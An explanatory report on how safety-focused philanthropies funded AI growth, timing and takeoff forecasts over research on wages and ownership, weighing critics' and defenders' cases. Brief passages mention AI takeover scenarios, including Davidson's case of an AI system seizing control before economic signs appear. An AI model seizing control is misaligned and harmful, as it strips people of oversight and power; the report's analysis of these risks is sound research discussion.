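# Growth Forecasts and the Distribution of AI's Gains in Donor-Funded Economic Research

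## Two kinds of economic question about AI, and who pays for the answers

Economists ask two kinds of question about artificial intelligence (AI). Growth questions are about how much AI will add to the world's output, and how soon. Distributional questions are about who receives the gains, including what happens to wages, prices and taxes, and who owns the machines. Even a firm answer about growth can leave the distributional questions unanswered. If AI makes the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, wages might soar or fall, and the machines might belong to most households or to a few companies. Since about 2020, philanthropies concerned with catastrophic risk from AI have paid for research on growth, its timing and the computing power behind AI. There is dispute over whether they neglected distribution, and if so why.

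### What 30% growth means, and for whom

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives an equivalent formula, the number of people in the world times their average income. The two are roughly equal because whatever buyers spend becomes someone's income. Since the formula uses average income, GWP doubles whether everyone's income doubles or one person receives the whole gain.

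Explosive growth means growth in gross world product above 30% a year. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3%, roughly the world's pace since 1900, doubling takes 23 years, within the 20–30 years that Davidson gives for the present. At 30%, it takes 2.6 years. After a decade, the economy would be about a third larger at 3% growth and almost fourteen times as large at 30%. Davidson compares this with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Davidson put the probability that AI drives explosive growth this century at 10% or more, and added that it would not necessarily be a good outcome.

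Whether growth from AI would benefit a given person depends on how the world divides its income. The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software (including AI systems) and other capital. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, puts world output at about $100 trillion a year and the labor share at about half.

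A hypothetical economy shows how the same growth can leave people richer or poorer. A hundred people, all of them workers, produce $10 million a year. Half of it goes to wages, so each earns $50,000. Output then grows explosively, by 30% in a year, to $13 million. If the labor share stays at one half, the average wage rises to $65,000. If the labor share drops to 35%, the average wage falls by 9% to $45,500, and the owners of capital receive $8.45 million. If all hundred people own equal shares of the machines, each collects $84,500 in addition to the reduced wage, and everyone is 30% better off than before. If ten people own all the machines, the other ninety receive only the reduced wage and are poorer than before.

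Wages can also rise while the labor share falls. The average wage equals the labor share times output, divided by the number of workers, so it falls only when the labor share shrinks faster than output per worker grows. After ten years of 30% annual growth, the labor share in this economy could fall from 50% to under 4% before wages dropped below their starting level. Neither a collapsing labor share nor rapid growth is therefore enough to show whether wages are rising or falling.

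Distributional analysis is research on who gains and who loses, through wages, prices, taxes and ownership. Good examples come from a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize its chapters in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. In one, Restrepo models a long run in which labor's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Athey and Morton show how a country that imports AI could suffer both as its workers lose jobs and as monopoly suppliers of AI reduce what their pay will buy. Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

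### How soon: takeoff speed and compute trends

A growth forecast also needs a date, which depends partly on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of valuable work to doing nearly all of it. Davidson's 2023 report measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. If AI reached the first threshold in 2030 and the second in 2033, takeoff would have lasted three years, the median in the report's simulations. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

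The fuller *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI's capabilities from their effects. Regulation or safety concerns could keep capable systems out of the economy, so capabilities could advance quickly while their effects take decades. The report treats the effects as harder to forecast and probably more important.

Compute trends are measurements and extrapolations of the growth in computing power used to train and run AI. If the computing power behind the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in three years. Forecasters often also adjust for better software. Davidson calls the product of computing power and software efficiency "effective compute", and gives the example that one calculation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Forecasters can use these trends to turn a guess about how much computation an advanced system needs into a guess about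 when somebody can afford it, but not to predict who will own the computers.

### Transformative AI as a rate of growth

These forecasts are linked by the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) introduced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It meant, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, in which one of several ways to qualify was that AI could do, unaided and at about the cost of human staff, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its total wages. This criterion uses wages to measure how much work AI can do, and does not cover what happens to the people who had been earning them.

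The early concept was nevertheless broader than economic output. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, illustrated the size of the intended change by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. Forecasters narrowed the concept when they needed something they could count. Ajeya Cotra, a senior analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the working definition was AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Davidson's 2021 report gives Cotra's threshold as AI that raises growth in gross world product to about 20–30% a year.

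That definition measures importance without regard to distribution, so a world where pay rises in step with output and a world where a few shareholders collect nearly all of the gain are equally transformative. Cotra told Filan that the definition deliberately considers only AI's impact on the world, and leaves open questions such as whether the AI has feelings and whether it is one program or many. Leaving out distribution is stranger, since distribution is itself an impact on the world. Karnofsky had described a cause's importance in terms of how many people it affects and how deeply. A general collapse of wages would score high on both counts, but measuring importance by a growth rate leaves it out.

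The definition set a target for a forecast, and nobody offered it as a complete account of human welfare. A seismologist's magnitude scale doesn't show whose house will fall down, but it is still the right measure for deciding how many rescue teams to train. The reports had a similar purpose. Davidson writes that Open Philanthropy wanted to know the size and timing of AI's effects to decide how much weight to give AI risk against its other causes. Cotra told Filan that a believable case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, at a probability in the tens of percent, would move more of the funder's money toward AI. Such a question is decision-relevant, meaning its answer could change what a funder or a government does.

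The takeoff research is built the same way. It weights each cognitive task by what people earned from it in 2020. Workers receive about half of a $100 trillion economy, so automating a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year, whoever gets the money. But the *Takeoff speeds report* does raise a distributional concern, about power rather than income. It includes concentration of power among its reasons to care about speed, because a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI to spread, so fewer actors would have it.

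Research on "transformative AI" can include income distribution. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists both income distribution and economic growth among nine grand challenges for the field.

### Who pays

Safety donors are the philanthropies and individuals who fund work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, and relies on Coefficient Giving to find and assess grants. Other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The organization also funds global health, including malaria work, and farm animal welfare, so it divides its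 attention between AI and other causes.

That competition follows stated rules. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) listed three criteria for choosing a cause: importance, tractability (how much philanthropic money can help) and neglectedness (how little money and attention the problem already receives). Because of the third, a funder can pass over a problem it considers grave. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) raised the complaint that the organization does too little for American democracy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it does spend on the United States, but doesn't spend more partly because the field is less neglected than others.

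Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the smaller safety donors, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Gift in support of Erik Brynjolfsson’s work at Stanford* records a 2024 gift from him for research on the economics of transformative AI.

AI companies and their foundations now pay for economic research too, and much of it is about workers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has staff who study how people use Claude and how AI is affecting the labor market. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the company also promises $200 million for outside research on how to prepare for AI's economic effects, including ways to share the benefits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports that its affiliated nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, plans to spend on jobs and economic impact as well as medicine and AI resilience.

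Academic labor economics has its own, older sources of support, including universities and general research foundations. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft back the NBER initiative behind the conference volume. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* invites early-career economists to apply for grants to study topics such as how AI displaces workers.

These sources of funding overlap, so nobody can infer a paper's subject from its sponsor, or its sponsor from its subject. Good Ventures lists a grant, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for a Stanford workshop on the economic and societal impacts of transformative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson's research lab helped organize the workshop. He also co-edited the NBER volume, and Tallinn supported his work.

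### Who chooses the question

A funder's influence on research depends on its arrangement with the researchers. Karnofsky, Cotra and Davidson wrote as Open Philanthropy staff, for the organization's own use. Davidson thanks Karnofsky for prompting the work on explosive growth and Cotra for guiding it. In-house research like this is the most direct evidence of what a funder wanted to know.

Grantees have more freedom than staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Epoch as adding new programs on the economics of AI. If a grantee publishes little about wages, the reason may be the grantee's own interests or the funder's decision to support that group over others. The distinction between staff and grantees can also be unclear, since people at Epoch wrote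 the code for Davidson's takeoff model.

Research paid for by an AI company raises a different worry. The company sells the product whose effect on jobs is being studied, so it has a commercial stake in findings about wages that a philanthropy does not have in the same form. It also holds usage records that outsiders cannot see. The distinction between company and philanthropic funding may be getting less clear. In September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for donations from new AI fortunes. Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

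There are three views of this research. Critics say safety donors funded work on growth and timing but little on wages, inequality and ownership, because their worldview made those subjects look secondary. Defenders say a funder of catastrophic-risk work needed to know how large AI's effects would be and how soon they would come, and that this is enough to explain its choice of questions. A third group says distribution is itself a source of catastrophic risk, because people may lose their influence over economies and states that no longer depend on their work. This process is known as gradual disempowerment.

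## The case that the research reflects the donors' worldview

Few critics have written about the growth models themselves. Most of the published criticism is about the field of AI safety, its donors, and the movements those donors come from. The case that donors' beliefs steered economic research toward growth and timing, and away from wages, has to combine arguments that different people made for different purposes, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

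### Judging by totals

Many safety donors, and many of the researchers they support, draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the movement has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement's roots to utilitarianism, the theory that the best act is the one that produces the most total well-being. They also describe a surrounding culture that prefers to settle moral questions by calculation. The objection is that people who judge by totals will treat distribution as secondary, because total income stays the same when money moves from one person to another.

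That is true of total output. It isn't true of total well-being if, as economists usually assume, an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. In a common version of this assumption, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income does everyone the same amount of good. Take the hypothetical economy of a hundred workers in which ten people own all the machines. At first each owner receives $550,000 a year and each of the other ninety receives $50,000. After output grows by 30% and the labor share drops to 35%, the owners receive $890,500 each and the others $45,500. The change in total well-being is

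10 × ln(890,500 / 550,000) + 90 × ln(45,500 / 50,000) ≈ 4.8 − 8.5 = −3.7.

Output has risen by almost a third, but total well-being has fallen. If all hundred people owned equal shares, the same growth would raise total well-being by 100 × ln(1.3), or about 26. Utilitarians therefore have good reason to care who owns the machines. Open Philanthropy has used the logarithmic assumption to compare grants in its global health work, so it was familiar with the idea. The decision to define transformative AI by the growth rate of output left distribution out.

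The objection has more force because many effective altruists are longtermists, who see improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. Suppose that eight trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save, on average, eight billion future lives, as many as there are people alive today. A generation's lost wages look small beside that, unless the loss has lasting effects. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, one of the philosophy podcast's hosts illustrated where such reasoning can lead by saying that effective altruists once argued for deworming children in Kenya ahead of funding their schools, and that some now put AI ahead of both.

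Extinction matters more than either wages or growth in this arithmetic. A donor who cared only about human survival would be interested in how fast world output doubles only as a sign of how powerful AI will be and when. Longtermism can therefore explain why wages were not a priority, but critics who want to explain the focus on growth must also appeal to the donors' belief that growth is a good measure of AI's power, which is a belief about evidence more than a moral commitment.

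### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader ideological criticism. They treat transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as overlapping movements with common origins, and call them by the acronym TESCREAL. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, became a dominant goal. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that almost nobody would be talking about AGI now without these ideologies.

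Two parts of the critique bear on economics. The first concerns distribution in the broadest sense, or who the future is for. Torres argues that the movements define an existential catastrophe as any failure to reach a particular utopia, and that this utopia, which involves re-engineering humanity and settling space, has no place for most people. The second concerns the premise of the forecasts. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that she would rather see engineers apply AI to specific problems, such as diagnosing disease, than try to displace human intelligence. A model of what happens when AI can do every cognitive task starts from the project she wants to abandon.

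Neither DAIR's presentation nor Torres's account discusses growth models or research on wages; both criticize the wider ideology. Applying the critique to economists requires assuming that people who model full automation also want it, when a forecaster could equally model it as a warning. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It covers people who want to live forever and people who buy malaria nets, so it predicts little about which economics paper a donor will support. Torres also concedes that many employees of AI companies reject these visions of the future or do not know of their connection to them.

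### A community that makes forecasts

The most detailed study of how the AI safety field forms its beliefs is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues from Princeton. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In the abstract, which Princeton CITP posted for a talk by Ahmed, they name four activities through which the community forms and spreads its ideas: online community-building (through career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

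Ahmed told Overthink that the work began in 2022, when the group looked at what the FTX Future Fund was paying for. The fund was the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose company later collapsed in a fraud. The group also examined 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that grew out of effective altruism, and Ahmed interviewed people in the field. They concluded that the four activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI may be ten years away gives a student a reason to change careers. A career adviser directs the student to a fellowship, and the student then writes research that cites the forecast.

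Ahmed described a community that was not very large in 2022 but had rich backers, both philanthropies and individual technology billionaires, and whose members posted research on forums without peer review. 80,000 Hours had recommended the field partly because so few people worked on it, a reason that Ahmed points out funding has since made obsolete. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of the money as just another grant. A forecaster wrote in *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* that a tournament on AI progress, run by Open Philanthropy and the forecasting site Metaculus, was the best-funded project of its kind they knew of. The forecaster would not have relied heavily on its forecasts for an important decision.

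This is good evidence that forecasters and funders move in the same circles, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are biased. Testing for bias would require comparing them with outsiders' forecasts or with what later happened. The study also lacks a comparison group. Labor economists have their own favorite books and conferences, and senior people who pass on their interests to students, so they too would count as an epistemic community. Ahmed's examples are also mostly computer scientists and students, who may have come to the subject differently from the economists.

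A closed community does more harm if nobody outside it checks its work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on how to make AI systems behave as people intend and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, and a single person coded it. The growth research did better in at least one important case, as Open Philanthropy published outside economists' reviews of Davidson's 2021 report.

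The forecasters also don't all believe the same things. *aog's Shortform*, a series of posts on a forum popular in the field, describes Epoch AI, the Coefficient Giving grantee, as having its own thinkers and beliefs, including that powerful AI is a long way off. Three of the people named in the posts, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. A donor hoping to instill caution about AI is unlikely to have planned that. The forecasters do agree on which quantities are worth estimating, such as computing power, dates and growth rates, and Ahmed's account fits that kind of agreement better than it fits agreement on the estimates themselves.

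### Donors with money in AI companies

Some safety donors have also invested in the companies that build AI. Campos and Schiff describe the early case of Peter Thiel, who was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations to work on extinction risk from AI. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz as a participant. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, while the Future Fund was making grants on AI safety.

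There are family ties as well. Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's research on explosive growth, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, and joined the company himself in 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* mentions another marriage, between a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving and Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit that a leading tester of AI models grew out of. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith, but the article points out that the conflicts look bad regardless.

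Donors have taken some steps to separate their investments from their giving. In 2025, Moskovitz reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. This means he won't personally profit from those shares, though a philanthropy that stands to receive the proceeds will have more to give away if the company does well. Disclosure is uneven. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. But when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its public notice disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

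The research agenda mostly predates the investments, which makes the argument that it serves the donors' financial interests less persuasive. Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 and Cotra circulated her draft on its timing in 2020, before Anthropic existed. It is also unclear why an investor would want to avoid the subject of wages. A forecast of enormous growth may well raise the value of AI shares, and talk of mass unemployment may invite taxes, but the same donors used the growth research to justify spending on the dangers of AI, including work toward regulation that AI companies may find costly. Anthropic pays for research on the labor market, even though it has more at stake in public opinion about jobs than any of its investors.

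Torres doesn't put much weight on money either, and told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for the AI companies. The holdings are a good reason to demand disclosure, but they explain little about why researchers modeled growth instead of wages that the donors' existing beliefs don't already explain.

### What safety research leaves out

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that safety researchers concentrate on misuse, manipulation and existential risk and pay relatively little attention to AI's medium- and long-term effects on society. They think the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of agency and economic dignity at work.

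They argue that when AI can do a skilled task cheaply, the supply of that skill jumps and its price falls, so the people who sold it earn less or nothing. Investors are largely safe because their wealth comes from ownership. As early signs, the authors cite a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators did. Rapid job changes also make it harder for households to borrow and save on the expectation of a steady career.

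They then accuse AI companies of rent-seeking, which means getting richer through political or legal maneuvers instead of by producing more. Their examples include lobbying for favorable rules and monopolizing training data, but their most developed example is copyright. To license every book and article in its training data, a company would have to negotiate with millions of owners. That could cost more than losing a lawsuit, so the company trains on the work first and argues about payment later. The gains go to a few firms in rich countries, while poorer countries remain customers.

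The remedies go well beyond research. Hazra and colleagues want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, require watermarks on AI output, and make companies disclose what they trained on. They want workers and their unions to have a say in AI policy, and developers to release their data and models openly and pay royalties to the people whose work they used. One royalty scheme they favor uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each contributor the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a model would earn $60 with only Ana's books, $40 with only Ben's, and $80 with both. Ana adds $60 if she joins first and $40 if she joins second, so she receives $50. Ben adds $40 if he joins first and $20 if he joins second, so he receives $30.

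Hazra and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh to answer the objection that safety research should stick to catastrophes. A catastrophe can be decisive, such as a sudden AI takeover, or accumulative, building up through damage to the economy and other institutions. They class lost work and declining shared prosperity as accumulative.

Whether this is an omission depends on what AI safety is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of layoffs is safety research. On a narrower definition, Hazra and colleagues are asking safety researchers to do the work of economists, and their own bibliography lists many economists who have studied automation and wages for years. They also cite a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers for the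 claim that AI helps top scientists most, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had been a student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data.

The paper offers little evidence about donors. It contains no count of safety papers or grants by subject, and no discussion of philanthropists or growth forecasts. Some of its proposals would also meet resistance for reasons other than indifference to workers. Openly releasing powerful models, for example, would spread economic power but also let anyone remove the safeguards, which is the kind of risk safety donors pay people to reduce.

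### Choosing topics or choosing people

A donor can shape a field by telling researchers what to study or by paying people who already wanted to study what the donor cares about. Critics often conflate the two, though the evidence for them is very different.

Open Philanthropy set its own staff's research topics, including Davidson's. There is nothing sinister about an employer assigning work, but anyone who thinks the question was too narrow can fairly hold Open Philanthropy responsible.

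The evidence suggests that selection, rather than pressure from donors, explains the views of outside researchers. The people Ahmed describes to Overthink had typically read the field's blogs and a few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and formed their concerns before looking for jobs or grants. Most of those she interviewed struck her as earnest, and not all considered themselves effective altruists. Erik Brynjolfsson had been writing about technology and work for many years before Tallinn supported his research in 2024. None of these critics gives an example of a donor telling an outside economist to study growth instead of wages. Donors have also funded people who disagree with them. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. Transformer, which published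 the complaint about insularity, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

Donors can still tilt a field by choosing whom to fund. Imagine a hundred economists who each write one paper a year, ninety on wages and ten on growth. If a donor gives the ten growth economists enough money to double their output, growth's share rises from 10 papers in 100 to 20 in 110, though nobody has changed subject. Graduate students then see where the jobs are, and some switch to growth. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that longtermist money works as a funnel, drawing scientists and policy specialists into one way of thinking. Transformer reports a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity partly to the tastes of grantmakers, and two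 academics joked that students need advisers and funders need recipients.

A donor's motive doesn't make a result false, however the donor exerted influence. Ahmed and her colleagues call an understanding of the community's culture crucial to evaluating its claims. That understanding can help a reader decide which claims to check first, but the reader still has to check the claims themselves. Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth depends on whether machines can replace people in production and research, and an economist who distrusts Open Philanthropy can examine that as well as anyone. Selection creates a problem that checking papers one at a time will not reveal. A minister who reads twenty sound studies of how fast output could grow, and none of who would own the machines, will learn a lot about the size of the gain but not who will get it.

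## The case that growth and timing were the questions that mattered

Open Philanthropy's staff were dividing a budget among causes, not briefing ministers, and they had to decide how much to spend on AI. Defenders of the growth research say this decision depended on the size and timing of AI's effects, and that even a good study of wages would not have changed it.

### What the funder wanted to know

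Davidson wrote in 2021 that the funder could use estimates of size and timing to choose among projects within AI risk, as well as to weigh AI risk against other causes. A scholarship that takes six years to turn a student into a researcher makes sense if transformative AI is thirty years away, but little sense if it is four years away.

Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether to try to speed AI up or slow it down. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, quote a 2020 post in which their colleague Luke Muehlhauser asked whether speeding up AI would raise or lower the odds of a good outcome. Faster growth might make politics less zero-sum, but it might also leave less time to develop safeguards. This uncertainty gave Open Philanthropy a reason to study growth itself, and also its distribution, since growth is unlikely to ease political conflict in a country where most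 people get none of the gains.

Davidson also wanted to check the work of a colleague, Cotra, whose draft put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Under her growth-based definition, an economy that keeps growing at 3% a year until 2100 has not had transformative AI. If economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth, Cotra's probabilities were far too high, and the funder risked spending heavily on a mistake.

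The economists he consulted did expect something like 3%. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, through 2100. Davidson gave this limited weight because the experts did not specialize in forecasts that long and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey also gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and included no questions about extreme outcomes. He concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss Cotra's estimate.

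This is weaker than agreeing with Cotra. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth at 10% or more, which is a minimum but still far below 80%, and he gave at least 25% to a future in which growth slows until the economy takes about fifty years to double. Ben Jones, a Northwestern University economist whom Open Philanthropy recruited as a reviewer, thought even the possibility of 30% growth implausible, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. A check of this kind doesn't need a wage forecast, because 3% growth would have refuted Cotra however the world divided its income.

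### How a takeoff estimate can change a decision

Cotra has since argued that takeoff speed is behind most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she writes that even many skeptics now expect AGI within ten years, but they expect it to change the world slowly. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but not if AGI adds only half a percentage point to growth.

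The *Takeoff speeds report* measures the speed of AI's effects using gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of gross world product. It mentions unemployment and military power as alternatives, but Davidson chose GDP because it goes along with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilization. That was a reasonable choice for a funder worried about who could overpower whom, though a labor ministry would have picked unemployment.

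Suppose a government needs five years to build an agency that can inspect advanced AI, and starts when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, because that is when voters notice. If takeoff lasts fifteen years, the agency opens ten years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. If takeoff lasts three years, the median in Davidson's simulations, the agency opens two years after that point. A government that believes the three-year figure has to start before voters notice, and accept that it may be preparing for something that never happens.

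Suppose that preparing early costs a government $50 million, prevents $1 billion of damage if takeoff is fast, and achieves nothing if takeoff is slow. Preparing early is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 50/1,000, or 5%. Research that raises the government's estimate from 2% to 30% therefore changes what it should do, but research that raises the estimate from 30% to 60% does not, even if it is better research.

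Donors face a similar choice about when to spend. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note from the research institute Forethought, says that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if powerful AI comes soon. Building up AI safety research in China is worth more if powerful AI comes late, because the work is slow and China's attitude is more likely to matter by then. The note compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, suggests that experts who can start today should concentrate on 2027. It suggests that funders should plan for something closer to 2035, because there are too few trained people and established projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly.

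A fast takeoff isn't simply a reason to rush, either. Davidson points out that if the difficulty of building AGI is fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up AI development.

A donor could also wait for clear evidence of danger before spending much, but a fast takeoff makes this riskier because it leaves less time between the first clear warning and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which Davidson expects to be some of the most useful research.

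But growth statistics would be a poor warning of danger from AI. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after developers have built dangerous capabilities. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until an AI system seizes control, so the danger never shows up in GDP. The defense is therefore stronger for research on timing and takeoff than for research on growth. Growth forecasts helped to show how much was at stake and whether Cotra's estimate was believable, but measuring what AI systems can do is a better way to watch for danger.

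### What a forecast is worth

A funder can put a rough price on a study by multiplying the chance that it changes a decision by the improvement that would result. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of moving $100 million to uses that do 20% more good per dollar. Moving the money would be worth as much as an extra $20 million, so the study is worth

0.10 × 0.20 × $100 million = $2 million.

Ninety percent of such studies change nothing, and they are still a bargain at half a million dollars each.

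Some real studies have cost much less. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 to Epoch AI for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations" related to AI. With the same $100 million at stake and the same 20% improvement, the grant would need slightly less than a 1% chance of changing the decision to pay for itself.

Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to challenge its forecasts. In 2023 it held a contest for arguments that could shift its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how great the catastrophic risk would be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and first prizes of $50,000. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that, Berger and Oehlsen say, strongly challenged its thinking at the time. The contest fits the defenders' account well because its two subjects were the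 beliefs on which the AI budget most obviously depended.

The $2 million figure assumes the study is right. If one in four of the decisions it changes goes the wrong way, and the money does 20% less good instead of 20% more, the study's value halves to $1 million. The figure also assumes the funder has not already decided. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a high priority in 2016, five years before Davidson's report, so the report could only have affected how much it spent and on what. Berger and Oehlsen include forecasts of timelines and takeoff speeds among the work they find valuable, but they don't name a grant that such a forecast redirected.

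Critics can use the same formula to defend research on wages. Even if a funder has no program on AI and wages, and so no budget for a wage study to raise or lower, the study might lead it to start one. If the study had only a 2% chance of doing so, and the program moved $500 million to uses 20% better, the study would also be worth $2 million. Whether research is relevant to a funder's decisions depends partly on which decisions the funder is willing to consider.

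### Who was already studying what

Defenders' second argument is that research on growth was neglected. Labor economists had studied automation and wages for decades, with their own journals and funding, while few economists took explosive growth seriously. Early studies of a subject usually add more knowledge than later ones, so a donor with a limited budget would learn more by funding research on growth.

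The literature on wages was large. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) draws on a handbook chapter about skills and tasks, a study of robots and American jobs, and an overview of the "task approach", which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that machines can take over one at a time. It also cites "Computing Inequality", a 1990s paper on whether computers had changed the labor market. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites a 1962 article on how the division of income relates to the rate of growth.

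The National Bureau of Economic Research also supported this research, and held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. Its AI initiative had money from Sloan and Microsoft. That money wasn't reserved for studies of wages, but it shows that economists interested in AI did not have to depend on safety donors.

Evidence that economists neglected explosive growth comes mostly from people who wanted them to study it. Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, said in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that economics was "dropping the ball". He thought economists refused even to consider AI that could broadly replace workers, partly because they had often been right to doubt earlier predictions of technological revolution. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* called publishing academic papers on transformative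 AI "a nightmare" and blamed reviewers who dislike unfamiliar models.

These complaints come from interested parties, but economists' publications partly support them. Davidson found that most papers projecting world output to 2100 treated technological progress as set outside the model, so AI could not speed it up. As late as September 2025, according to Agrawal and colleagues, Brynjolfsson opened an NBER conference by asking economists to "suspend disbelief" about what AI might soon do, and told them the profession needed to "radically increase" its attention to AI.

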